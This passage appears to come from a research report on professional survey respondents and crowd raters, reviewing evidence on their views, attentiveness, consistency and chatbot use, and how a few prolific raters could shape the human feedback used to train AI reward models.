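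Other records show that some repeats do succeed. *A hierarchical clustering approach to identify repeated enrollments in web survey data* cites a study in which Konstan and colleagues compared email addresses, payment records and internet addresses. They found that 11% of the sample were repeat responses and that one person had enrolled 65 times. Morning Consult's respondent who completed one survey through four panels is a smaller example. Limiting how much each account can do would not stop such people.

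### Newer records and missing visits

The browsing histories date from 2018 and 2019. None of the three samples came from Prolific or Mechanical Turk, although some participants also used Mechanical Turk. The percentages therefore are not estimates for those platforms or for any panel today.

More recent browsing data contain signs of the same behaviour. For a report on how Americans spend their time online, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston used a browser extension to record desktop browsing between June 2024 and December 2025. According to *Gmail alone beats 300,000 sites as Alphabet takes 35% of desktop time*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, they started with 6,499 users and removed 1,891 (29%) who had either visited only survey sites or spent over 90% of their browsing time on one site. The article does not give separate figures for the two reasons,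 so the number who visited only survey sites could be anything from a few to nearly all of those removed, though there were evidently enough for the researchers to need a rule.

Browser extensions and stored histories also miss some of what people do online. Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026) notes that participants could switch to private mode at any time and acknowledges that this skews the results slightly. Browsers don't keep private sessions in their history either, so the 2018 and 2019 Facebook and Lucid data have the same gap. Some people may also use one browser for paid work and another, or a phone, for everything else. If they donated only the work browser's history, surveys would seem to fill nearly all their time online, and definitions based on a person's share of visits or time would count too many professionals. The rule of 100 survey visits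 a day is less prone to this error because it doesn't depend on how much other browsing is recorded.

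## Surveys that compare the views of frequent and infrequent respondents

Most studies of professional respondents ask people how many surveys they take or how many panels they belong to, then compare the views of those who report high and low numbers. These counts are rough, but researchers have used them to compare views on a wider range of topics, including voting and soup, than they have with browsing histories.

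Much of the research on panel quality compares panel members with the general public rather than with each other. *A critical review of studies investigating the quality of data obtained with online panels* (Callegaro, Villar and colleagues, 2014) describes a Dutch project that put the same questions to members of 19 opt-in panels in 2006. On average, 90% of respondents said they had voted, but actual turnout was 79%. The panel members evidently differed from the public, but these figures don't show whether the busiest members differed from the rest.

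Concentration affects a dataset's results only if frequent and infrequent members answer differently. Suppose a panel's members choose the shorter of two chatbot answers 60% of the time on average, and the public would choose it 50% of the time. If frequent and infrequent members both choose it 60% of the time, the dataset will show 60% however unevenly they share the work. If frequent members choose it 80% of the time and infrequent members 50%, the result could fall anywhere between 50% and 80%, depending on how much of the work the frequent members do.

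For *Research on "Professional Respondents" in Nonprobability Panels* (2023), Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin asked 3,331 members of AmeriSpeak, a probability panel, and 5,855 members of opt-in panels how many surveys they had completed in the past 30 days. The median in this 2022 research was 3 on AmeriSpeak and 10 on the opt-in panels. The opt-in members averaged more than five surveys a week, or over 21 in 30 days. That is about twice their median, so a minority must have taken far more than the others. The researchers work for NORC at the University of Chicago, which runs AmeriSpeak, and they recommend probability panels partly for this reason. They compared only how often people took surveys and how many panels they had joined, not their views.

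### Political knowledge and interest

Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, compared political views within one panel. They used a survey of 1,000 American adults that YouGov ran in two waves, before and after the 2010 congressional elections. Respondents reported completing an average of 4.5 online surveys in the past four weeks and belonging to 2.25 panels. In their main analysis, the researchers estimated how people's answers changed with each additional survey or panel, without setting a threshold for "professional".

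People who belonged to more panels knew less about politics, followed it less closely, voted less often and held more moderate views.

| | Members of one panel | Members of three or more | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew which party controlled the House of Representatives | 91% | 74% | 38% |
| Followed politics "most of the time" | 73% | 48% | – |
| Said they voted in 2010 | 89% | 74% | 45.5% |
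| Called themselves moderate | 21% | 31% | – |

The figures for the public come from a Pew telephone survey and an official population survey. On both measures, people who belonged to several panels were closer to the public than people who belonged to only one. Removing frequent survey takers, as some in the industry recommend, would therefore have made this sample less representative.

The gaps remained after the researchers controlled for age, race, gender, income, marital status, education and full-time work. They estimated that members of ten or more panels scored nearly a full point lower on a knowledge scale from 0 to 4 than members of one panel, and were 15 percentage points less likely to vote. Weighting the sample gave similar results. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted surveys instead of panels. Among people who had taken five or more surveys in the past four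 weeks, 31% got all four knowledge questions right, compared with 51% of the others.

The frequent respondents did not seem to be rushing. They took slightly longer on average and were no more likely to straightline, and those who had taken more surveys were less likely to drop out before the second wave. But the frequent respondents skipped more questions, said "don't know" more often and gave more junk answers to open questions. When the researchers also controlled for political knowledge, five of the six links between frequent survey taking and these habits were no longer statistically significant. Many of the people who skipped a question or said "don't know" may not have known what to answer.

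This is good evidence of a real difference on one panel, but it may not apply to others. The survey was long, took place in the middle of an election campaign and may have attracted people who follow politics unusually closely. The panel members as a group knew more about politics than the American public, and the frequent survey takers were more moderate than the other members. Hansen and colleagues mistakenly cite the survey as evidence that opt-in panel members know less about politics than the public and hold more extreme views. The mistake is easy to make because only a group within the panel had the lower knowledge scores.

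### Shopping and media habits

Market researchers have mostly worried about whether heavy survey takers buy different things from other respondents. Gittelman and Trimarchi, two executives of a New York research firm, argue in *Are hyperactive respondents different?* that heavy survey takers do. They analysed 18,561 responses from 17 American online sources between May 2008 and February 2010. They describe hyperactive respondents as people who belong to several panels, take many surveys and have often been members for years, and compared people on each of these measures.

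The study used 37 questions to sort respondents into four types of shopper. Almost half of the people who took three or fewer surveys a month fell into a type that bought high-tech products, downloaded music and bought on credit instead of waiting. A disproportionate share of those who took more than 30 a month fell into a type that used coupons and bought American-made goods. The people who took the fewest surveys were also more likely to use social networks, download videos and send instant messages.

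Age could explain part of this. Gittelman and Trimarchi set quotas so that the whole sample matched the census on age, income, gender and ethnicity, but frequent and infrequent respondents could still differ on these traits. If the frequent respondents were older, they would probably have downloaded less music in 2009 however many surveys they took. Gittelman and Trimarchi do not compare frequent and infrequent respondents of the same age, so their results can't show whether demographic weighting would close the gap. They recommend blending several panels and use their own shopper types as the target for the blend.

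Three larger firms reached a more reassuring conclusion about their own panels. Ipsos' *Heavier Responders in Online Survey Research* (2006), a joint study with the NPD Group and TNS, had about 1,000 panel members rate each of 14 new product ideas. Overall, 37% gave one of the two most favourable answers about whether they would buy the product, compared with 31% of those who said they had taken more than 30 surveys in the past month. This heaviest group was only 3% of the sample, and leaving it out did not noticeably change the average scores.

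The firms' figures also allow a rough estimate of what would happen in a labelling job that used these panels. Respondents had taken an average of 7.9 surveys in the past month. If we take the middle of each band of survey takers, the heaviest 3% must have averaged about 50 surveys each, or roughly a fifth of the total. If each person's rating counted in proportion to the number of surveys they took, this group would supply a fifth of the judgements, but the 37% would fall only to about 35.5%, because their views were not very different from those of other respondents.

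The three firms had a commercial reason to present their panels as well managed. The result also depends on how many heavy respondents a panel has. Among people who belonged to at least two companies' panels, 4% of the sponsors' members had taken more than 30 surveys, compared with 13% of one unnamed competitor's. The groups of survey takers may also have seen different products, which could explain some of the gap in their ratings.

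Other studies give conflicting evidence on whether there is a gap. Hillygus and colleagues describe a 2006 analysis in which Smith and Brown compared people active in two or more panels with other respondents on 3,054 measures. Only 4.6% of the measures differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, tested a new soup on 17 panels in 2008. Callegaro, Villar and colleagues report that 37% of people who had been on a panel for three years or more would recommend the soup, compared with 50% of those who had joined within the past three months. But Gittelman and Trimarchi report that the foundation found the number of surveys people took made no apparent difference to whether they intended to buy. Length of membership and frequency of survey taking may therefore need separate tests.

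### Choices on a Swedish panel

Sandorf, Persson and Broberg (2020), in *Using an Integrated Choice and Latent Variable Model to Understand the Impact*, separated the two. They also used the panel's own records of how many surveys each member had completed, rather than relying on memory. The 2,014 respondents came from a Swedish probability panel. Each made eight choices, and each time could either keep their existing electricity arrangement or pick a hypothetical contract that offered money in return for limits on power use.

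The researchers found that taking surveys often was almost unrelated to having long experience with them. They called people "hyperactive" if they took many surveys a month and completed most of those they started, and "experienced" if they had long membership and a high lifetime total of surveys. Both were matters of degree. Hyperactive respondents were somewhat less likely to keep their existing arrangement. Their choices were also harder to predict from the contract terms, while experienced respondents' choices were easier to predict.

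Of these studies, this one comes closest to the comparisons that raters make for AI developers. Its choice model extends the formula used to fit reward models to more than two options, so the effect can easily be restated for a choice between two. If an average respondent would choose the better option 73% of the time, someone about one standard deviation more hyperactive would choose it about 71% of the time. The shift away from the existing arrangement was also small, at about 4% of the standard deviation between individuals, and was only marginally significant.

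Sandorf and colleagues nonetheless conclude that hyperactive respondents greatly affect the results. When they added the two kinds of professionalism to their model, the average payment people seemed to want for accepting the strictest limit on power use rose from 209 to 831 kronor. The measured differences between hyperactive respondents and others look too small to cause a fourfold rise, so some of the rise may come from how the larger model fits the data. The researchers also did not separate the effect of survey taking on people's choices from the effect of age, although hyperactive respondents tended to be younger. The panel was also not very active. Its busiest member in the sample averaged about 16 surveys a month, half of what Gittelman and Trimarchi's most active group reported.

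### Money or interest

Hillygus and colleagues suspect that people who take many surveys do it for the money, whatever the topic, while occasional respondents take part when the topic appeals to them. A political survey would then attract occasional respondents who love politics and frequent ones who don't particularly care about it. The rival view is that frequent respondents take so many surveys because they are unusually interested in the subjects covered.

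The evidence on motives mostly supports the first account. Zhang, Antoun and colleagues (2019), in *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels*, used four American surveys from 2008 to 2011, each with about 2,400 respondents. They classified people as professional, average or novice by how many surveys they had completed and how many panels they belonged to. The professionals were the oldest group and the most likely to say they had joined mainly for money, but the novices were the most likely to give poor answers. The researchers compared motives, demographics and response habits but not opinions, and they did not weight the data.

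Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, used data from 19 Dutch panels that together reached 90% of the people who answered online market research in the Netherlands. Of the 18,999 members invited, 9,514 completed the questionnaire. The researchers used a statistical method to group people with similar answers into four types, from professional to altruistic. According to Sandorf and colleagues' summary, about 17% were professionals, who took more surveys, belonged to more panels and were more often motivated by money. The professionals were also more likely to be women and to be unemployed, and reported worse health and lower satisfaction with life, but did not differ in age, education or religion.

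Matthijsse and colleagues focused on answer quality and concluded that professionals were not a great threat to it. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Hillygus and colleagues describe, the differences between professionals and others disappeared after the researchers controlled for gender, income and how urban their area was. This is compatible with the American finding that a gap in political knowledge survived similar controls, because careful respondents can still know little about politics.

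Money is only part of the reason people take surveys, even among the most frequent respondents. In the Ipsos study, 46% of people who took more than 30 surveys a month said their main reason was financial, compared with 33% of those who took ten or fewer. But the share whose main reason was enjoyment was also higher in the more frequent group, at 23% compared with 16%. This only partly supports the explanation based on interest, because people can enjoy filling in questionnaires without caring much about topics such as elections or electricity.

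The best evidence for the interest account comes from the browsing study by Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues, in which professionals on Lucid followed politics more closely than other respondents. On YouGov they followed it less closely, as in the 2010 survey. How each company finds respondents could explain the contradiction. If YouGov's occasional members answer mainly when a political survey appeals to them, professionals will look uninterested by comparison. Lucid sends people to whichever survey needs someone with their characteristics, so its occasional respondents have less chance to choose politics. Professionals on the two panels could then be about equally interested in politics, but less interested than other respondents on YouGov and more interested than those on Lucid. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people about their motives and their interests. Hillygus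 and colleagues did not ask about motives in their election survey, although they found in a separate Mechanical Turk survey that frequent survey takers more often took part for the money.

Studies of whole panels can't settle the dispute, because they compare panel members with other people rather than frequent respondents with infrequent ones. *Comparing participation motives of professional and non-professional respondents* (Silber, Stadtmüller and Cernat, 2023) found that 407 members of a German online panel took part mainly for the topic and the incentives, while 1,137 people recruited from a sample of addresses cared mostly about the topic and the purpose of the study. But it counted everyone on the panel as professional, however few surveys they took. *On the Internet, No One Knows You're an Activist* (Hopkins and Gorton, 2024) studied 11,000 Pennsylvanians on an unpaid panel and found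 them very politically engaged compared with the public. This is consistent with the idea that people join out of interest when they aren't paid.

### Preferences about AI responses

None of these surveys asked people to judge an AI system's answers, so they offer no direct evidence on whether frequent participants prefer longer, more cautious, more flattering or warmer responses. More recent work has not filled this gap. Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues compared political views in 2025. In *The Price of Convenience*, an essay on commercial panels in political communication research, Jost (2026) writes that the evidence is still mixed on whether people who join panels for small payments differ from the public in their politics and trust in institutions.

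Some of the differences that market researchers found would probably disappear in comparison data. If heavy survey takers are harder to impress, they will give every product a lower score. But a rater comparing two responses has to choose one even if they dislike both, and the reward model is trained only on that choice. Harshness therefore affects the model only if the rater is harsher about some kinds of response than others.

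A gap in knowledge could matter more. A rater who knows little about politics is less likely to notice a false claim in an answer about an election, and may prefer that answer to a correct one that sounds less confident. A rater who must pick the better of two answers also can't say "don't know", as the frequent respondents in the 2010 survey could.

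## Tests of attention, consistency and practice

A very active rater could share everyone else's views and still produce different data. They might not read the responses, might answer differently if asked again, or might answer out of habit after hundreds of similar tasks. Researchers often group these problems as poor "data quality", but *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) distinguishes inattentive respondents from unreliable ones, who answer differently at different times, and from people who lie or misunderstand the instructions.

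Inattention, inconsistency and practice effects can easily occur without one another. Someone who always picks the response on the left can look consistent without reading anything. Someone who reads both responses carefully may find them equally good and choose differently on another day. An experienced rater may read everything and answer consistently, but prefer longer responses because choosing them has never led to a rejection.

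These problems also affect a reward model differently. Suppose attentive raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and a rater who supplies 30% of the comparisons clicks at random. A will then win 71% of the comparisons in the dataset, and the gap between the two rewards will shrink from 1.39 to 0.90. Random clicking weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it. A habit of choosing the longer response could reverse it, and an attention check would not detect that habit.

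### Familiarity with the tasks

A well-known experiment asks people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 lives. Some read that the first programme will save 200 people, and others that 400 will die under it. The two descriptions are equivalent, but people choose the programme more often when they read about lives saved. Someone who has already seen one version may recognise the other and notice that they mean the same thing. Researchers call this familiarity with common tasks non-naivety, and it could reduce the difference between the groups.

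In 2015, Chandler and colleagues gave participants in a large replication project the same 12 experimental tasks again, a few days, a week or a month after the first round. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially among people whose version of the task had changed. Because the same people took part both times, differences between frequent and occasional participants can't explain the drop.

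In 2008, Toepoel, Das and van Soest compared experienced members of a survey panel ("trained") with newly recruited ones ("fresh"). In three experiments they varied the number of questions on a screen, the answer categories and the layout of a five-point scale. These changes affected the two groups in much the same way. But the trained members finished faster, chose the first answer options more often, and gave more similar answers to questions on the same screen. The researchers took this as a sign that trained members used shortcuts. Because the two groups were different people, the study cannot show whether people learned those shortcuts through practice or whether those who stay on panels were always inclined to use them.

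Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) studied more than 11,000 people on ten online panels and one in-person panel, using experiments of the kind that underlie many attempts to influence behaviour. How strongly people responded depended on their experience, attentiveness, reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge. Two panels with equally attentive members could therefore still produce different results.

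The shortcuts found by Toepoel and colleagues are probably more relevant to AI feedback than the shrinking effects found by Chandler and colleagues. A rater seldom sees the same two responses twice, so there is little to recognise, but someone who has made 2,000 comparisons has had time to develop shortcuts. If raters tend to prefer the first option, a developer can randomise the order of the responses, which turns the habit into random noise. A preference for long answers, bullet points or a confident tone is harder to remove because it looks the same in the data as a genuine opinion. Neither study tested whether rating AI responses creates such preferences.

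### Attention among experienced workers

Anthropic relied on Mechanical Turk's Master status when recruiting some of its raters. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a test of such workers by Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues in *The hidden cost of using Amazon Mechanical Turk for research*. The researchers recruited 564 Americans with Master status, an approval rate of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. They paid $22 an hour, about seven times the site's US median. Participants read about an imaginary technology product, then filled in two long questionnaires.

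In total, 126 of the 564 people (22.3%) failed at least one of three checks. Ninety-four failed an "honesty check", which asked about their own effort and whether their data were valid. Thirty-one failed a check in which they had to strongly agree with obvious statements, such as that they would rather eat fruit than paper, and 27 finished too quickly to have read the text at 200 words a minute. Some people may have failed more than one check, so between 32 and 58 people (6% to 10% of the sample) failed at least one of the two that did not rely on self-assessment.

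Age, gender, income, marital status, race and schooling did not explain who failed. The study shows that Master status and good pay did not guarantee attention. It had no comparison group of ordinary workers, so it does not show whether Masters were more or less attentive than other workers.

Other evidence suggests that experienced workers were more careful. In July 2020 a group of political scientists surveyed 409 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 95%. They flagged responses from workers who had suspicious internet addresses, claimed several rare traits (such as having an artificial limb and belonging to a gang), or omitted the date or wrote it in a non-American format. By this broad definition, roughly 35% of all responses were suspect, but only about 10% of those from people who said they had completed more than 1,000 tasks. These experienced workers were also 38%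 faster than people who had completed 500 to 1,000.

The largest recent comparison is *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a preprint that Stagnaro and colleagues developed into an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. The researchers surveyed 13,053 people from nine sources and measured attentiveness, effort, honesty, speeding and dropping out. They also recorded how many studies people took and how often. Samples with demographic quotas tended to represent the population better, but their responses were often of lower quality.

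A published summary of *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* reports that professional respondents scored higher on response quality. Prolific and Connect were in the top group, while Lucid and unrestricted Mechanical Turk were at the bottom. The research firm CloudResearch, which owns Connect, uses the result in its advertising (*Connect*, 2026). Professionals were more common in the less representative samples, so some of their advantage could come from the platforms they used. Prolific and Connect vet their participants, and under 10% of them answered on a phone, compared with about 70% on Lucid. To separate the effect of experience from that of the platform, researchers would have to compare frequent and infrequent participants within each sample.

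Careless people may also drop out before they become experienced. If researchers reject their work, they lose access to many tasks and may never reach 1,000 approvals. The most active workers would then look careful even if they had learned nothing from experience. People could also learn to recognise attention checks with practice. Someone who has seen dozens of questions like the one about eating paper could notice it and answer correctly while skimming everything else.

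Response time cannot replace these checks. Rettig and Blom (2024) tested whether members of a probability panel had read a text of varying length, then compared the results with how long they took. Response time alone would wrongly label fast readers as inattentive. Professional respondents in the browsing study also finished faster without becoming less consistent, so a minimum response time could needlessly remove many of the most practised people.

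### Answers written with AI

A participant who pastes questions into a chatbot can give good answers without reading them. Attention checks do little to catch this, because a chatbot can pass them too. Estimates of how often this happens range from under 1% to 9%, though they measure different things.

The higher figure comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which analysed three studies with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. A program recorded keystrokes and flagged people who pasted text or typed far fewer characters than their answers contained. The researchers checked each flagged case by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted answers they had apparently not typed, and had probably used AI or another outside source. These people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their answers to questionnaire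 scales were less consistent. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which suggests some were using proxies.

The lower figure comes from a preprint by Prolific's Andrew Gordon and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Gordon thinks the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were much worse than the answers chatbots gave to the same survey.

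Prolific funded the preprint and has an interest in its result. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI chatbots could infiltrate online surveys, points out that outsiders can't check the claims because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans had completed. The trial is a good test of whether the tool can detect an AI system that takes a whole survey on its own, but it says less about detecting a person who takes most of the survey and pastes in one answer from ChatGPT, which is what the keystroke program is meant to detect.

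*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Workers who used ChatGPT every week donated their chat histories, which the researchers matched to 712,930 submissions on a research platform. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but they used it for only 1% of submissions. That share had not detectably risen in more than three years. A rate per person can be many times higher than a rate per submission because someone who gets help in one study out of a hundred still counts as a user. The chat histories would not show help from other chatbots.

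People also have more reason to use a chatbot when a study asks for written answers than when it asks for ratings. A figure of 9% of participants in three particular studies is therefore compatible with 1% of submissions across 127,000 studies.

None of the three projects lists a link between AI use and experience among its main findings. The Prolific preprint included only people with high approval ratings, so it could not compare them with people who had poor records. Guntuku found that 5% of workers were responsible for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. These workers may have been among the busiest on the platform, or they may have been moderately active but used ChatGPT unusually often.

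For AI feedback, Guntuku's most worrying finding is that half of the assisted submissions involved fixed answer options. Comparisons also have fixed options, so there is no text for a detector to examine and no typing for a keystroke program to record. A rater who asks ChatGPT which response is better adds ChatGPT's choice to the dataset as a human one. If that rater supplies a fifth of the comparisons, a fifth of the "human" feedback comes from a chatbot. The risk of losing payment isn't much of a deterrent, since researchers almost always paid for assisted submissions, even when they had banned AI.

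### Asking the same rater again

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency in AI feedback itself, using two public datasets. In PRISM, people talked to AI models and scored their responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Neither dataset included a planned test of whether people would give the same answer twice, so the researchers searched for cases where a rater happened to judge similar items.

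The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. They compared two items only if the same rater had judged both and their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the score changes in both datasets.

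| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Many of these pairs are not true repeats. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and only 44 of those came from the same model. In the 71 pairs without identical responses, the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores.

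In the 44 exact repeats, the scores were 15 to 90 points apart, with an average gap of 35. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. The researchers judged that in 25 cases the rater probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. In four, the rater seemed confused or inattentive, and in one the rater had a real but unsettled view. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. They also examined only repeats where the scores disagreed, so the 44 cases don't show how often raters contradict themselves.

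When the researchers searched PRISM more widely, they found 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median rater's rate of 56.4% seems to come from this wider search. But PRISM asked participants to give different scores to several models' responses to the same prompt, and the wider search probably included those responses. It found 26,582 pairs with identical prompts, or about 19 per rater, far more than people would be likely to produce by typing the same thing twice.

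PluriHarms has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. The paper treats three of the pairs as equivalent, but in each of the other four it treats one prompt as more harmful, so that prompt should get a higher rating. In one of those four pairs, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asked the same about teenagers. Going by the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters had correctly rated the more harmful prompt higher in 106 of the 240 inconsistencies.

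The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. Raters gave the two versions scores within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Gaps of more than 30 points were more common for the reactor pair (24.2%) than for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Wording affected some people's judgements, but three pairs are too few to show how often this happens in AI feedback generally.

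### More and less consistent raters

To compare raters with each other, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, using labels on which three AI models agreed. For each rater and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores.

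Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Each random set has as many scores as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means their scores vary as much within a theme as across all the prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies about midway between the two. The paper's abstract presents 13 points as the change that filtering would cause, but that is the gap between the halves.

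The researchers also simulated a developer with a small budget. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting scores above 50 as yes votes. Drawing only from the more consistent raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent raters changed it on 11 prompts. The paper gives a figure of 18.6%, which is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150, or 18.7%). No developer would apply both filters at once, so 11% is probably the better estimate of how many verdicts filtering would change.

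Among 97 PluriHarms raters, the researchers found at most small associations between inconsistency and race, gender, LGBTQ identity, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological scores. They did not test how many studies or rating tasks people had completed, so their results don't show whether busy raters are more or less consistent than others.

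### When a filter removes opinions

Traits hardly mattered, but less consistent raters tended to see less harm. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would therefore tend to keep those who saw more harm, and might end up with a more cautious model.

Careless answering could explain this. Random scores average 50, so if attentive people would score most of the dangerous prompts above 50, careless raters will look permissive whatever their real views are. Removing them would then make the data more accurate. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

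The ratio may also penalise people who draw fine distinctions. Suppose two people each rate five prompts about privacy and five about animals. One gives every privacy prompt 90 and every animal prompt 10, for a ratio of 0. The other looks at the details of each request and, in each theme, gives two prompts 90 and three prompts 10. This person's ratio is about 1.1, slightly worse than random, even if they would give the same scores a year later. Their average harm rating is also lower, at 42 compared with 50. A filter based on this ratio would remove them for judging harm more selectively.

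Scores on harmless prompts could help separate the two explanations, because careless raters would score those prompts too high, while people with permissive views would score them low. Ghafouri and colleagues compare only overall averages and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Simple attention checks are less likely to exclude people for their opinions, because a question about eating paper has a right answer. In the comparison of nine samples, two checks near the start raised the average quality score from 0.771 to 0.822 without making the samples less representative. But the researchers measured representativeness by demographics and social attitudes, so people who fail the checks could still have different preferences about AI responses. A check that catches one kind of carelessness can also miss another. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*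 (Atske, 2026) reports that removing bogus respondents generally improves a poll, but that no single method does so reliably.

A better test of consistency is to show raters the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. They say a reliable estimate needs 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At those rates, a rater would have to make roughly 190 to 400 judgements, so the test works only for the busiest raters.

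Dropping every rater whose consistency can't be measured could make an uneven dataset even more uneven. Suppose ten raters make 500 comparisons each and another 90 make 20 each, too few to measure each person's consistency. The ten busy raters supply 74% of the data, and would supply all of it if the developer dropped the other 90. The developer could instead keep the occasional raters' comparisons and pool their repeats. One repeat from each of the 90 would be enough to estimate how consistent they are as a group.

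## What AI developers have published about who gives the feedback

Outsiders can't judge how far a few busy raters could sway a model without knowing how many people took part and how many comparisons each made. AI companies keep most of this information private, but some companies, academic groups and volunteer groups have released feedback datasets and papers that describe the raters. In the best-documented early dataset, about 20 people at one point accounted for most of the data. Some later public datasets spread the work far more evenly, but outsiders can't tell whether the private data behind commercial assistants has changed similarly.

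### Anthropic's prolific raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its comparisons. Raters held open-ended conversations with AI models. At each turn they wrote a message, read two responses and chose one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, roughly four per conversation.

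Anthropic began by inviting American workers with Master status on Mechanical Turk. Its researchers assessed only the most prolific of those who accepted, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. From this group they chose a list of "select" workers and kept working with them for the rest of the project. Workers therefore had to produce a lot of data early on to get a lasting role.

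The 80% figure applies to the data at the time of that review, when the average member of the group had produced about 4% of it. Anthropic later also hired people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and ended up with about 30 select workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. These workers received the high-priority tasks, while other Mechanical Turk workers mostly did harmlessness tasks on a less regular schedule.

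Work remained uneven within the select group. In a typical week, its Mechanical Turk members made 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons, or four to six times as many per person as its Upwork members. Bai and colleagues explain that the Mechanical Turk members accepted more work, and that Anthropic paid them per task, which encouraged quick conversations. It paid Upwork members by the hour. (Mechanical Turk workers as a whole supplied about 80% of the datasets, which is a separate figure from the 80% that the 20 prolific workers produced.)

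The total number of raters for Anthropic's dataset is uncertain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 in a comparison of public datasets. That is also the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Another 28 select workers answered it too, so the true total is probably higher. Small groups of raters were common at the time. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

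### What the prolific raters controlled

Anthropic's raters chose their own questions, unlike people who take surveys, so a rater who made 4% of the comparisons also set the topics for 4% of the data. If that person mostly asked about cooking, the reward model would learn a lot about what they liked in a recipe but little about what they liked in tax advice. The researchers discouraged repetition and sent the select workers ideas over Slack, such as asking the model to rewrite a Reddit post as a newspaper article. The researchers also suspected that raters drifted towards more esoteric conversations after doing the task many times.

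Bai and colleagues weighted all comparisons in the dataset equally, but left out those where the rater had marked the weakest available preference. If two raters did the same amount of work, the one with firmer opinions would have had more comparisons in the final dataset.

Anthropic's researchers chose raters by their writing because they assumed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well. When they had raters review each other's conversations, a person's performance as a reviewer poorly predicted the quality of the conversations that person wrote. The researchers warn that these measures were noisy, partly because the models kept changing and harder topics produced more disagreement, so the result counts against the assumption but doesn't refute it. It gives little reason to think that the select workers were better judges than the people Anthropic passed over.

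Anthropic did not screen raters by how often they agreed with anyone else. Its researchers later compared the raters' choices with their own on about 320 pairs of responses, and the choices matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the two groups always agreed on some pairs and matched only by chance on the rest, they would have shared a view on about a quarter of the pairs.

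Much of that disagreement may have been noise. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This could happen if raters made many haphazard choices that partly cancelled out in training. The researchers also suspected that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the rest of the test data.

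Mistakes that most raters make do not cancel out. Bai and colleagues told raters in their instructions that "lying isn't helpful", but raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to score answers with links higher, even when the links do not work.

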